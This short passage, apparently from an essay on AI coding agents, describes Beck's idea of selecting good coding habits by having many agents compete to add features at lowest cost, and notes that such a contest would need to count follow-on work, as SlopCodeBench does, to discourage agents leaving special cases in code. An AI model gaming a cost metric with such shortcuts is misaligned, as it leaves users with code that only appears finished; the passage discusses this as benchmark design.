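Beck suspects that detailed instructions are the wrong approach. He has tried careful prompts, smaller steps and larger steps, and thinks he may be making a common mistake in AI, which is trying to write down human expertise instead of using more computing power. He imagines instead giving a million agents the next feature to build in a large project. Each would decide how much to tidy the code first, and the ones that added the feature at the lowest cost would win. Repeating this across many features and projects could select for good habits without anyone describing them.

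Such a contest would reward tidying only if it saved more work than it took within the same feature. To discourage an agent from leaving special cases in its code, the contest would also have to make the agent build the next feature on that code, as SlopCodeBench does, and count that work too.
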